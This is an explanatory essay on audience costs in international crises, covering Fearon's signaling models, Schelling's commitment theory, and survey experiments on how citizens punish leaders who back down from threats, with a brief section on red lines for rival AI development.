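# Audience costs and whether public red lines bind leaders

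## What it means for a red line to bind a leader

In international politics, a red line is a publicly stated limit that the speaker says or implies will bring a response if crossed. The phrase took on this sense in the 1970s; "a line in the sand" is an older expression for the same thing. Governments have drawn red lines around invasions, missile tests, uranium enrichment and the use of poison gas. They may threaten an air strike or sanctions, and they often leave the response vague on purpose.

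Political scientists disagree about what such a statement does to the person who makes it. Some think it makes a leader less free, because voters and political opponents will remember the words and punish a leader who does not respond when the line is crossed. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, gave this idea its standard form, a model of a crisis in which the domestic penalty for backing down, called an audience cost, grows as the public confrontation goes on. Others think the words matter little. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, searched crises since 1945 for leaders constrained by audience costs and found hardly any. The dispute is easier to follow once the terms are defined, because "she had drawn a red line, so she had to act" can mean several things, and the theory concerns only one of them.

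### Why words alone are cheap

In January 2017 North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, said his country was preparing to test a long-range missile. Donald Trump, then the US president-elect, replied on Twitter, "It won't happen!"

The tweet was an attempt at deterrence, which means persuading an adversary not to do something by threatening consequences. In *Crossing the Red Line*, Robinson, Diehl and Pack (2014) distinguish deterrent threats, which aim to keep things as they are, from compellent threats, which aim to change them in the threatener's favor. Most red lines are deterrent in form. A red line against a program that is already running is harder to classify, because the rival can obey it only by stopping something.

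Whether the tweet could deter Kim depended on its credibility, meaning how likely Kim thought it that the United States would follow through. He could doubt the threat even if the president meant it, because he could observe American ships and aircraft but not American resolve, the willingness to accept the consequences of standing firm. He also had to consider that the tweet might be a bluff, a threat that the speaker does not intend to carry out.

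An invented example shows why talk alone does so little here. Suppose Kim thinks there is a 30% chance that the new president would really use force. If tweeting a threat carries no penalty, a president who would never use force has as much reason to tweet as one who would, because both want Kim to stop. Kim therefore learns nothing from the tweet, and his estimate stays at 30%. Now suppose that retreating from a public threat would hurt a president so badly that only half of those who would never use force dare to make one. Out of 100 possible presidents, the threat now comes from 30 who mean it and 35 who do not, so Kim's estimate should rise to about 46%. It would rise further if fewer bluffers dared. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* makes much the same point in general terms, noting that nobody can credibly reveal private information when others know of an incentive to bluff, and that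 the usual remedy is a signal too damaging for an unresolved person to send.

A leader who sincerely means a threat may still not carry it out. In 1954 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, announced that America would answer even minor aggression against its allies with general nuclear war. *Introduction: Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) recounts that the economist Thomas Schelling shared a common worry about this policy. If an ally was attacked, the president would have to choose between suicide and surrendering the ally's territory, and might well prefer surrender, even if he had fully intended to act when the policy was announced. Schelling argued that a government can tie its own hands by arranging beforehand for going back on its word to be impossible or to have severe consequences. Public threats might do this, if breaking them really does have such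 consequences.

Reiter thinks leaders rarely want to bind themselves, because doing so may drag them into the wrong war. If he is right, leaders deliberately leave themselves a way out of most of the red lines they draw.

### What a leader can do when a rival crosses the line

Leaders generally draw red lines hoping never to have to act on them. Holper, an expert who spoke to the German broadcaster DW for *Political 'red lines'*, says the speaker does not want to impose heavy sanctions but has to if the other side crosses the line, which it may well do. Altman and Powers (2022) wrote *When Redlines Fail* as Russian troops massed on Ukraine's border and American officials faced repeated questions about their own red lines. They did not recommend giving up red lines, but the first problem they raised was that an adversary can ignore one.

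The leader then has three options. Enforcement means carrying out the threatened response. Open retreat means declining to respond while people generally acknowledge that the rival has crossed the line. Redefinition means changing the line's stated meaning so that the rival's action no longer counts as crossing it.

The 2017 tweet shows how hard it can be to tell the last two apart. North Korea tested an intercontinental missile that July, and the United States did not attack. If "it" in "It won't happen!" meant the test, the lack of an attack looks like open retreat. But in January the Carnegie Endowment (2017), a Washington think tank, had observed that the tweet, taken literally, seemed to promise that Kim would not acquire the capability to threaten the United States with a nuclear-armed missile. On that reading, a single test need not have crossed the line. An official who adopted this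 narrow reading only after the test, having let everyone believe the broad one, would be redefining the line, unlike an official who had held the narrow reading from the start.

So a fair judgment must rest on what people took the line to mean at the time, before anybody had a reason to reinterpret it. That shared understanding also limits how far a leader can reinterpret the line later. The Carnegie Endowment argued that once Trump's tweet was out, he had only limited influence over how North Korea, American allies and the American public would view it. It added that earlier presidents had found red lines against North Korea easy to set and difficult to enforce.

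Token responses are also hard to classify. If a leader threatens air strikes but only recalls an ambassador, and everyone agrees that the rival crossed the line, the episode is closer to open retreat than to enforcement. If the leader threatened only "consequences", almost any response can pass for enforcement, which is presumably one reason leaders use the word.

### The test of binding

A red line binds a leader only if the leader responds because of having declared it, and would not have responded otherwise.

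Enforcement alone does not meet this test, because many leaders threaten what they already mean to do. Snyder and Borghard, drawing on earlier studies of international crises, report that leaders who issued unambiguous ultimatums had almost always already resolved to fight, and that some used the diplomacy to justify an attack. In such cases the threat accurately predicted the leader's behavior but played no part in causing it. An observer who only counted how often states enforce their red lines would credit the declarations with much that would have happened anyway.

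A retreat also does not prove that the declaration carried no audience cost, because backing down may have hurt the leader and still been the better choice. Fearon allows for this in *"Credibility" is not everything but it's not nothing either* (2013), a Monkey Cage blog post written while President Obama was deciding whether to enforce his red line in Syria. Fearon says that if a past commitment now calls for something incredibly costly and against the country's current interest, the leader should accept the damage and not do it. He claims only that the damage from not following through can incline leaders to use force when they otherwise would not have, which restates the test of binding.

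In the same post, Fearon explains why it would matter if no line ever bound anyone. He observes that commentators often urge presidents both never to draw a red line they are unwilling to enforce and never to use force merely for the sake of credibility. But a president who strictly followed the second rule would decide every case on its merits at the time, regardless of earlier statements. Other governments could then learn nothing from the president's public statements that they could not have worked out from the country's interests. A threat can carry information only if it might change what the speaker later does. Leaders who can send such messages will therefore sometimes be pushed toward a fight that is not worth having.

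### Three losses that are easy to confuse

A leader who lets a crossing pass may suffer in several ways, and only one of them is an audience cost.

A leader who backs down loses the thing in dispute. Snyder and Borghard quote Fearon's distinction between this loss, which is the same however late the leader concedes and however far the crisis has escalated, and the additional costs that the crisis itself creates. If North Korea can now hit an American city, American voters have a grievance against their president that they would have even if the president had never mentioned the missile.

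Failing to act also damages the state's reputation abroad. Allies in Seoul and Tokyo may conclude that the United States will not run risks on their behalf. Some of this damage, too, would happen even if the leader had made no threat. Schelling compared it to the game of chicken, in which a person who is publicly invited to play and declines has already played and lost. A declared line may make the damage worse by adding a broken promise, but the foreigners who draw the conclusion cannot vote the leader out.

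An audience cost is the extra political damage a leader suffers at home for making a threat and backing down, compared with never having made it. It comes from voters who are angry that the leader said he wouldn't let something happen and then did. Some scholars use the term more loosely, for any public displeasure with a leader who fails to defend the nation's honor. Snyder and Borghard reasonably object that a hawkish public may punish weakness whether or not anyone made a threat, so such punishment doesn't show that the threat itself had any effect.

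The Monkey Cage post warns against concluding that there was no audience cost just because polls show that most citizens are glad their president did not go to war after all. Fearon says the right question is whether the leader would rather have kept quiet from the beginning than have threatened and backed down. A president can regret having mentioned a red line even if staying out of the war was popular.

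A little arithmetic ties these losses to the test of binding. Let C be everything that responding would cost the leader, in lives, money, risk of escalation and political trouble. Let S be what the leader would lose by letting the crossing stand even if nobody had ever declared a line; it covers the issue itself and the reputation that any bystander would forfeit. Let A be the audience cost. A leader who has said nothing responds when C is less than S. A leader who has drawn a line responds when C is less than S + A. The declaration changes the outcome only in the gap between the two:

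S < C < S + A

Say S is 50 and A is 10. If responding would cost 40, the leader responds with or without the line. If it would cost 70, the leader backs down and accepts the audience cost. The line binds only if responding would cost between 50 and 60. Audience costs can therefore be real and still seldom change what a leader does, if they are small relative to the stakes of war and peace. Snyder and Borghard take roughly this view in "The Cost of Empty Threats: A Penny, Not a Pound".

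The extra damage that a broken threat does to a leader's reputation abroad widens the gap in the same way as A, so a line could bind a leader who does not fear voters. Such a case would pass the test of binding without being evidence for domestic audience costs. Redefinition can reduce A itself. If citizens accept that the rival never crossed the line, most of the punishment for inaction disappears, the gap narrows, and a leader whom the threat would otherwise have bound can stay out.

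### Why AI raises the question

A missile launch either happens or does not, and everyone can see it. Progress in artificial intelligence, by contrast, shows up mostly as gradual increases in quantities such as training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) and scores on standard tests. A government that wanted to set a public limit on a rival's AI would have to pick a point on such a scale and defend the choice.

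*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which researchers disagreed about whether red lines are an effective way to govern AI that does AI research. Even supporters saw difficulties. Several argued that the more precisely a threshold is defined, the less closely it tracks the danger, and that a line drawn too early could hold back useful work. One former researcher at a leading laboratory nonetheless called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A vague line may track the danger better, but it leaves a leader room to say that nobody has crossed it yet.

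Some strategists have proposed that states threaten preventive action against a rival that goes too far, meaning an attack or sabotage to stop the rival from becoming stronger later. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to disable AI projects that threaten them, and call the system of mutual deterrence based on that expectation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also considers deterrence promising but warns that it could lead to military escalation. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) looks for ways to reassure governments that might attack because they fear a rival's AI will leave them defenseless.

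Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a rival with vastly more powerful AI would put other states' survival at risk. In the terms used above, they expect S to be enormous. If it were plainly enormous, a state would act whether or not its leader had announced a limit. The harder case comes earlier, when the rival's latest model is only slightly more capable than the last and an attack could start a war. The loss from letting one more step pass may then look small, and the leader's own earlier words may be the main reason to act.

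Suppose a leader has publicly told a rival not to train any model beyond a stated amount of computation, and the rival's use gradually rises to slightly above that limit. Would the leader enforce the line, openly retreat from it, or redefine it? Would the leader have acted differently if they had never declared a line?

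## How a public threat can lock a leader in

The theory of audience costs grew out of a puzzle about haggling. A buyer and a seller may both prefer any price within a certain range to losing the sale, so each would give way if sure that the other would not. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that the advantage goes to whoever can give up the freedom to make further concessions and prove it to the other side.

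In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. Insisting on $16,000 does not help, because the seller suspects that the buyer would pay more if pressed. But suppose the buyer has made an enforceable bet with a third party and will lose $5,000 by paying more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost the buyer $22,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to the buyer. The buyer can now truthfully refuse, and the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling noted that the seller could undo this commitment by finding the third party and offering a modest sum to call off the bet.

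Governments rarely place bets of this kind, but their representatives can make public promises. Schelling noticed that negotiators often seem to make statements meant to rouse public opinion against any concession. If critics are sure to call even a small retreat appeasement, retreating will hurt the leader politically, and a foreign government can see this. A public promise is also harder to undo than a bet, because a rival cannot easily pay several million people to release their leader from it. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he got the idea in graduate school from reviews of a book on game theory, then saw it in practice throughout five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

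A public threat works only if the audience learns both what the leader demanded and what the leader finally accepted, and the rival understands the leader's predicament. Otherwise the leader has given up flexibility for nothing. Schelling added that a convincing commitment usually rests on a principle rather than a bare number. A union that vows to accept no less than $2.07½ an hour invites the question of why it would not take $2.02¼, because a continuous scale has few natural stopping points apart from round figures.

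Even leaders who would dread carrying out a threat, such as Dulles's threat of nuclear war, may want to be unable to back out, because they never have to act on a threat that succeeds. Schelling compared this to a driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop. If the other driver realizes this, he yields because only he can still prevent the crash.

The tactic fails badly if the other driver has also sped up. Schelling imagined a buyer and a seller bargaining by letter. Each signs a binding final offer before receiving the other's, and they end up committed to prices at which no sale is possible. A commitment also comes too late to deter if the target of the threat has already done what it forbids.

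In most of Schelling's examples, a person is either committed or not, though he remarked that a commitment may also grow firmer through a series of actions. Fearon built his 1994 model around that gradual process.

### The point of lock-in

Fearon treats a crisis as a war of attrition, a contest that each side hopes to win by outlasting the other. *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining* (Özyurt 2014) restates the rules in simple notation. Two states dispute a prize worth v to each. At every moment, each leader can escalate, quit or attack. If one leader quits, the other state gets the prize, and the leader who quit incurs an audience cost of c × t, where t is how long the crisis has lasted. If either leader attacks first, both states get −w, where w is the cost of war minus whatever the state expects to gain by fighting.

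The letter t stands for the amount of escalation so far. A leader adds to it by repeating a red line at a press conference or moving ships toward the rival's coast. The letter c stands for how quickly the penalty at home grows with escalation. Fearon assumes that it does grow, and in his account people share an expectation that a leader who concedes after deploying troops deserves more punishment than one who concedes outright. Another reason, Özyurt suggests, is that a leader who keeps to a hard line gradually persuades more people of it, and so has more to lose by dropping it.

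Quitting at the start counts as zero, so w measures how much worse fighting is than conceding immediately. In the previous section's terms, w corresponds to C − S, the cost of responding minus the loss from letting the crossing stand, and c × t corresponds to the audience cost A.

After some escalation, a leader who quits gets −c × t and a leader who attacks gets −w. Attacking becomes the lesser evil once c × t is greater than w. Lock-in therefore occurs at

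t = w/c

Suppose v = 10 and w = 6 for both states, but state 1 has the stronger domestic audience, with c1 = 2 and c2 = 1. State 1 then locks in at t = 6/2 = 3 and state 2 at t = 6/1 = 6.

If both leaders know all these numbers, they can work out how the crisis would end. At t = 3, state 1 would start to prefer fighting to quitting. State 2 would then have to choose between quitting, at an audience cost of 3, and a war costing 6, and it would quit. State 1 therefore has no reason to quit before t = 3, because it can win the prize by holding out until then. State 2's leader can foresee this at the start. Waiting would only increase state 2's audience cost, so it quits at once, when that cost is still zero.

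The prospect of audience costs settled this crisis without a fight and without voters punishing any leader. Leaders who expect heavy audience costs avoid empty threats, so researchers rarely observe the costs where they are largest. Political scientists call this a selection problem.

State 1 wins because it locks in sooner, which depends on each state's cost of war (w) as well as the strength of its audience (c). If war would cost state 2 only 2, state 2 would lock in first, at t = 2, and state 1 would have to give way despite its stronger audience.

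The formula also rests on the strong assumption that the penalty keeps growing, so that any leader who escalates for long enough will eventually lock in. But a real leader can lose office only once, which limits the penalty. If losing office is equivalent to a loss of 5 and war to a loss of 6, no amount of public escalation will make that leader prefer to fight. This limit matters most for the gravest threats, where w is likely to be very large.

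### How threats inform a rival and cause wars

The leaders in Fearon's model know less than the two in this example. Each knows what war would cost their own side, but only the range of costs the rival might face. According to Özyurt, the crisis then has a horizon, a level of escalation beyond which nobody backs down. Leaders for whom war would cost less than the audience cost at the horizon never back down. All the others back down before the crisis reaches it.

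Suppose the prize and audiences are the same as before, and each state's cost of war is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 15. The horizon then falls at t = 5, where the cost of backing down is 10 for state 1's leader and 5 for state 2's. A state holds out to the end if its cost of war is less than its leader's cost of backing down. The probability of this is 2/3 for state 1 and 1/3 for state 2.

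These cutoffs are consistent with each other. If a leader of state 2 whose cost of war is exactly 5 holds out, they win 10 with probability 1/3 and fight with probability 2/3. Their expected payoff is 10/3 − 10/3 = 0, the same as from quitting at once. Leaders with a lower cost of war do better by holding out, and those with a higher cost do better by quitting. State 1's cutoff of 10 passes the same check if state 2 quits immediately with probability 1/3.

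State 2 concedes at once in a third of such crises. In four-ninths, one side escalates for a while, then backs down and incurs an audience cost. In the remaining two-ninths, both sides hold out until the horizon and go to war.

In Fearon's model, each side learns about the other as a crisis escalates. Before the crisis, state 1 thinks there is a one in three chance that state 2 will hold out to the end. If state 2 does not concede at the outset, that estimate rises to one in two. By t = 2 it has reached 70%, because many of the leaders who would eventually have backed down have already done so. By t = 5 state 1 is certain that state 2 will hold out. Leaders learn a good deal from a rival's escalation because it makes the rival's own retreat more damaging, so Kim Jong Un could have learned little from a tweet that carried no penalty for backing down.

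Escalation also gives leaders a new reason to fight. At the start of this crisis nobody wants a war, since conceding costs nothing and fighting always costs something. On the first day, a leader of state 2 for whom war would cost 4 would rather give up the prize than fight for it. At t = 5, giving it up would cost 5, so the leader prefers war. The leader then goes to war because of what he or she said earlier, which clearly meets the test of binding.

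In Snyder and Borghard's reading of Fearon's article, a side that has visibly locked in gets its way, but war can follow if both sides lock in before the confrontation has revealed which is more resolved. By the horizon in the example, each leader knows that the other will fight, but it is too late for this knowledge to help either of them.

State 1, with its stronger audience, is twice as likely as state 2 to hold out to the end. Fearon concludes that the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down, and he expects this to favor democracies. Only the relative strength of the two audiences matters here. If both were twice as strong, the horizon in the example would come at t = 2.5 instead of t = 5, but the probabilities of concession and war would stay the same.

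Fearon also finds that publicly observable military strength and national interests have no direct effect once a crisis has begun, because leaders already took them into account when deciding whether to enter it. A government that knew it was hopelessly outgunned would have stayed out, so its presence in the crisis suggests that it has some private reason for confidence. The result depends on a demanding assumption, that leaders correctly weighed all the public information beforehand.

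### Rivals who will never quit

Whether a stronger audience always helps depends on why leaders hold out. In Fearon's model, they hold out because retreat would be worse for them than war. A stronger audience makes retreat worse still, so more leaders hold out, and the rival knows this.

Özyurt keeps the rules of the game but changes what the players are unsure about. Both sides now know the costs of war, but neither knows whether its rival is a "resolved" leader, who never backs down, or a "flexible" one, who will bluff for as long as bluffing is advantageous. A leader might be resolved because they believe people at home would never ratify a concession, or because they want to look competent before an election. The probability, before the crisis, that a given leader is resolved is called z, and a stronger audience does not raise it.

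In equilibrium, flexible leaders choose at random when to quit, so that the rival cannot predict it. Each state's rate of quitting depends on how fast the rival's audience cost rises. State 1's audience cost for backing down rises at a rate of c1 = 2 as it escalates. State 1 will wait only if state 2 is likely enough to quit in the meantime, which would give state 1 the prize and spare it the audience cost it has built up. The expected gain from waiting offsets the added audience cost when state 2 quits at a rate of c1/(v + c1 × t), which is 0.2 at the start. State 1 quits at a rate of only 0.1 at the start because state 2's audience cost rises more slowly.

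State 2 quits faster when it is flexible, which helps it if it survives the early stages. Its rival reasons that a flexible state would probably have quit by then, so state 2 gains a reputation for resolve faster by staying in.

Özyurt's first proposition puts this into a formula. Write Qi(t) for the probability that state i has quit by time t, and let j be its rival. Then

Qi(t) = 1 − (1 − Qi(0)) × v/(v + cj × t)

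Here Qi(0) is the probability that state i quits at once, and only one of the two states can have a positive probability of doing so. In the example, the crisis can last until state 1 locks in or state 2 has proved that it is resolved, whichever comes first. By then every flexible leader of state 2 must have quit, so Q2 must equal 1 − z.

Suppose z = 0.5. In this case, things go much as Fearon would expect. If state 2 never quit at the outset, the probability that it had quit would reach 0.5 only at t = 5. But state 1 locks in at t = 3, and no flexible leader of state 2 would want to stay in the crisis after that. The formula at t = 3 becomes 1 − (1 − Q2(0)) × 10/16 = 0.5, so Q2(0) = 0.2. State 2 quits at once with probability 0.2 overall, or 0.4 if its leader is flexible.

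At z = 0.8 the outcome reverses, and state 1, which has the stronger audience, is the one that may quit at once. Only a fifth of state 2's possible leaders are flexible, and they will all have quit by t = 1.25, well before state 1 locks in. After that, state 1 knows that its rival is resolved, so its own flexible leaders must also have quit by t = 1.25. The formula for state 1 gives 1 − (1 − Q1(0)) × 10/11.25 = 0.2, so Q1(0) = 0.1. State 1 therefore quits at once with probability 0.1 overall, and 0.5 if its leader is flexible.

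The advantage switches from one state to the other at z = v/(v + w) = 10/16 = 0.625, where state 2 would finish proving its resolve just as state 1 locks in.

| Chance that a leader is resolved (z) | Latest time at which anyone quits | Who may quit at once | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | State 2 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 3 | State 2 | 0.2 |
| 0.625 | 3 | Neither | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | State 1 | 0.1 |

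A leader would seldom believe that a rival is more than 62.5% likely to be immovable, but the threshold for the reversal falls when war would do more damage relative to the value of the prize. If v were 2 and w were still 6, the threshold would be 25%. A government threatening a dangerous war over something of modest value might therefore gain nothing from having a fierce domestic audience, and could even be worse off.

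Özyurt does not take this as a case against audience costs. The trouble in the model comes from a penalty that rises fast, not from one that is high from the outset. If two leaders' penalties rise at the same speed, the leader whose penalty starts larger has the advantage whatever z is. For a red line, this suggests that a single solemn declaration that carries a large penalty from the start may serve a leader better than a modest statement that the press slowly builds into a test of character.

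### Tying hands and sinking costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) compares two ways a leader can send a costly signal of resolve. Tying hands means creating audience costs, which the leader suffers later and only after failing to follow through. Sinking costs means doing something that is expensive immediately, such as mobilizing troops, whatever happens afterward.

Suppose a dispute is worth 10 to a leader who would never fight over it and 15 to a leader who would. To prove resolve by mobilizing, the second leader has to spend at least 10, since a bluffer would spend 9 to gain 10. If the rival then yields, the resolved leader gains only 5 overall. If the resolved leader instead makes a threat so publicly that breaking it would be ruinous, they keep the full 15 if the rival yields.

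Fearon concludes that leaders do better on average by tying their hands with a public threat than by spending money on mobilization. The drawback is that if the rival does not yield, the threat makes it politically harder for the leader to stay out, whereas money already spent gives no extra reason to fight.

Leaders in the 1997 model never bluff in equilibrium. A leader who means to fight if challenged loses nothing by making the strongest commitment available, because the penalty falls only on those who retreat. The rival can therefore infer that anyone who makes a half-hearted threat does not mean to fight, and will call the bluff. A bluffer cannot avoid this by copying the strongest threat, because once the penalty for retreat is worse than war, the leader will prefer to fight and the threat is no longer a bluff. When leaders signal through sunk costs instead, the resolved leader spends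 so much that a bluffer would lose money by matching it.

This prediction differs from that of the 1994 model, in which leaders escalate gradually and many back down partway. If the 1997 model is the better guide, leaders should almost never openly retreat from clear threats, whereas under the 1994 model they should do so fairly often and be punished for it fairly often too.

Neither model accounts well for vague threats, which leaders often make, in words or actions, and later back down from. Snyder and Borghard point out that Fearon acknowledged this in the 1997 article, calling such behavior "inconsistent with the model in an interesting way". He suggested that leaders may avoid full commitment for reasons that the model omits. A blunt threat also puts the rival's reputation at stake, may upset citizens who want peace, and may be taken by a hawkish ally as permission to start a fight.

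Many real signals combine the two types. Reiter describes the American garrison in West Berlin, which was far too small to stop a Soviet attack. Stationing it there cost money, so the United States was sinking costs. But the garrison also tied the president's hands, because an American president would have found it very hard to stay out of the fight if Soviet forces had killed those soldiers. When such a signal works, it is hard to tell which of its two costs impressed the rival.

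### When both sides commit themselves

In Fearon's 1994 model, wars occur because neither side can see what war would cost the other. Tarar and Leventoǧlu (2009), in *Public commitment in crisis bargaining*, removed that uncertainty and found that public commitments could still lead to war. When each side knows the other's costs, a leader has no need to signal resolve but can still use a public demand as leverage, as Schelling's house buyer used a bet. War becomes an equilibrium outcome when both sides do this.

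A hypothetical case shows how public threats can leave both sides worse off. Two governments are dividing a territory worth 10, and a war would leave each of them with 3. If no public is watching, they split the territory evenly and get 5 each. Now suppose one leader publicly vows to get at least 6 and would lose 4 by breaking the vow. An even split is then worth only 1 to that leader, who would rather fight. The rival knows this and settles for 4, which is better than the 3 it would get from a war. But if both leaders make the same vow, no division can give each of them 6. At least one would rather fight than accept less, so they go to war and get 3 each.

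If both leaders make the vow, together they have promised their publics 12 out of a territory worth 10. Any division breaks at least one promise, and the leader who broke it would need to receive 7 for the deal to be as good as fighting. So they fight, and each gets 3.

Neither leader would make the vow knowing that the other already had. But if each must decide without knowing what the other will do, there is an equilibrium in which each makes it half the time. They then go to war in a quarter of cases and average 4.5 each, compared with 5 each if neither could make public promises. This is the same problem as the crossed letters, except that here an electorate enforces the offers.

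Tarar and Leventoǧlu see their result as a rationale for secret negotiations. Schelling had similarly suggested that two parties who both fear a stalemate may try to enforce an agreement on secrecy. A leader who announces a red line publicly gives up the protection of secrecy. This is less dangerous when only one side has a public position to defend, but a rival may well feel obliged to declare publicly that it will do what the leader has forbidden.

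### What the theory takes for granted

All of these models rest on assumptions about politics that only evidence can support. Snyder and Borghard doubt most of them.

A threat has to be clear to lock a leader in. In the models, a leader either backs down or does not, and everyone can see which. Schelling noted that a commitment loses much of its value if the leader's constituents cannot tell exactly what would count as keeping it. A threat of unspecified "consequences" therefore creates very little audience cost and should do little to convince the rival.

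For the threat to work, the rival also has to understand the leader's position at home. A general who has never faced an election may see a foreign president's speech as a performance for voters. This is probably the worst case for both countries, because the president still faces the same political penalty for backing down, but the threat hasn't deterred the general.

Above all, a threat locks a leader in only if people at home punish the broken promise itself. Fearon assumes they do, and the models cannot show whether he is right. Citizens might care only about whether the policy turns out well. If so, they would treat a leader who threatened and backed down just like one who had kept quiet. The audience cost c would then be zero, and no threat, however public, would lock a leader in.

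## What citizens punish when a leader backs down

Real crises are poor evidence of whether citizens punish broken threats, because of the selection problem. Suppose half of all presidents would lose 24 points of approval by abandoning a threat, and the other half would lose 4. If presidents in the first group never bluff, every abandoned threat comes from the second group. A historian who studied those retreats would measure a loss of 4 points, although the average across all presidents would be 14.

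Researchers turned to survey experiments to get around this problem. People read a short story about an international crisis and then rate the president's handling of it. Researchers randomly assign the ending, so some people read about a president backing down from a threat that a cautious real president would never have made. The groups otherwise differ only by chance, so a large difference in their ratings almost certainly comes from the endings.

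### An invasion with two endings

Later researchers have mostly built on the experiment in Tomz (2007), *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*. Tomz asked 1,127 American adults about an imagined crisis in which one country sends its army to invade another. Some read that the president said the United States would stay out, and that it did. Others read that the president threatened to use force against the invader, but backed down after the invasion continued. Tomz also randomly varied the background, including the invader's form of government, motive and military power, so that the result would not depend on the details of one crisis.

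Support for the president who made a threat and backed down was 16 percentage points lower than for the one who stayed out. The United States let the invasion go ahead in both scenarios, so anger about the invasion cannot explain the gap.

Tomz also varied how far the president went before backing down. In some versions the president only spoke, and in others he displayed military force or made limited use of it. The penalty grew with escalation, as Fearon had assumed in his 1994 model. This gives the theory some support but doesn't fully test it, because the experiment compared people who read about different crises. A real public lives through the whole confrontation and may tire of it or come to think that backing down was sensible.

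An audience cost is, by definition, measured against a leader who never made the threat. The president in Tomz's baseline made no threat, but did publicly announce that the country would stay out. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, point out that a president could instead have said nothing. A president who announces a policy and sticks to it may earn a little credit for being straightforward. If so, 16 points slightly overstates the audience cost.

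### Why people disapprove

Fearon expected citizens to worry about their country's credibility and honor abroad, but they could disapprove of the president for other reasons. They may dislike leaders who say one thing and do another, or conclude from the failed threat that the president misjudged the situation and is incompetent. People who dislike threats of war would object to this one whatever happened next.

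Tomz asked the people who disapproved why they did. Levy and colleagues report that 72% cited the president's saying one thing and doing another. Excluding those who thought the president incompetent for misreading the situation lowers the share to 61%. Most were concerned about America's reputation for resolve, while a minority objected to the dishonesty itself.

These answers are only moderately good evidence. People cannot always say what shaped their opinion, and someone who has just read a story about a broken threat will naturally mention the broken threat. Varying the story and measuring how the ratings change is more reliable.

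### Two costs in one number

Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, argue that there are two penalties. The inconsistency cost is public disapproval of the gap between a leader's words and deeds, and the belligerence cost is disapproval of having made a threat at all. A president who threatened and backed down differs in both respects from one who stayed out, so comparing the two cannot separate the costs. Adding a president who threatened and then fought makes it possible to separate them.

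Three invented publics show what the extra comparison adds. The figures are percentages who approve.

| Invented public | Stayed out | Threatened and fought | Threatened and backed down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about kept promises | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Cares only about avoiding threats | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Hawkish | 50 | 70 | 30 |

In every row, the president who backed down scores 20 points below the one who stayed out, so Tomz's comparison would give the same result for all three publics. The belligerence cost is the drop from "stayed out" to "threatened and fought", and the inconsistency cost is the further drop to "threatened and backed down". The public that cares about promises imposes only an inconsistency cost of 20 points, and the one that dislikes threats imposes only a belligerence cost of the same size. The hawks reward belligerence with 20 points and take away 40 for inconsistency.

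A president who has already made the threat would face different incentives in the three cases. Carrying it out is worth 20 points with the public that cares about promises and 40 with the hawks. It is worth nothing with the public that dislikes threats, because that public penalizes the president for making the threat, whether or not the president follows through.

A pure belligerence cost is therefore a sunk cost. It may still impress a rival, since a leader who cared little about the dispute would be reluctant to incur it, but it does not bind the leader to the threat. In the first section's formula, a red line binds when the cost of responding falls between S and S + A, where A is the audience cost. Strictly, the formula should include only the inconsistency part of A. Using the whole of Tomz's gap could make a red line seem much more or much less binding than it is.

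Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2025) repeated Kertzer and Brutger's experiment in seven democracies in early 2023, asking respondents to rate the leader on a seven-point scale. The figures below, from *The Generalizability of IR Experiments*, are changes in that rating, so a minus sign means a penalty. The two parts add up to the total, apart from rounding.

| Sample | Backed down rather than stayed out (total) | Belligerence part | Inconsistency part |
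|---|---|---|---|
| United States, original study | −1.36 | −0.56 | −0.80 |
| United States, 2023 | −0.64 | +0.38 | −1.02 |
| Brazil | −0.87 | −0.07 | −0.79 |
| Germany | −0.91 | −0.50 | −0.42 |
| India | −0.29 | +0.53 | −0.82 |
| Israel | −0.75 | −0.55 | −0.20 |
| Japan | −0.65 | +0.08 | −0.73 |
| Nigeria | −0.52 | +1.44 | −1.96 |
| All seven, 2023 | −0.66 | +0.19 | −0.85 |

In the original study, about two-fifths of the apparent audience cost was a penalty for belligerence, meaning for threatening force in the first place. The replication found a total penalty in all seven countries, though on average it was half as large as in the original. People in every country punished leaders for inconsistency, meaning for not following through on the threat. Some punished belligerence while others rewarded it, and the average effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

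A Nigerian president would gain 1.96 points by following through on a threat, while an Israeli prime minister would gain only 0.20. A threat would seem to bind the Israeli leader more tightly if we looked only at the total.

Much of the variation comes from how hawkish people are. Kertzer and Brutger found that doves punish belligerence and hawks reward it, and the replication confirmed this. In its estimates, the most dovish respondents lower their rating of a leader by about 0.46 for threatening and fighting, and by another 0.39 if the leader backs down instead of fighting. The most hawkish raise their rating by 0.90 for threatening and fighting, but lower it by 1.35 if the leader backs down instead. The totals are fairly close, at −0.85 and −0.45, but just over half of the doves' penalty is for belligerence, while the hawks' is entirely for backing down.

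Hawkishness does not explain everything. Americans punished belligerence in the original study but rewarded it in 2023. Bassan-Nygate and colleagues suggest that the war in Ukraine may have made staying out of a foreign invasion less popular. If so, public opinion could shift between a leader's threat and the decision whether to enforce it.

### Breaking a promise to stay out

Comparing a president who fought with one who backed down is still a flawed way to measure how much citizens punish inconsistency, because the two presidents also differ in whether they sent troops. Hawks who wanted troops sent would prefer the president who fought even if they cared nothing for promises, so some of their apparent preference for consistency may be a preference for fighting.

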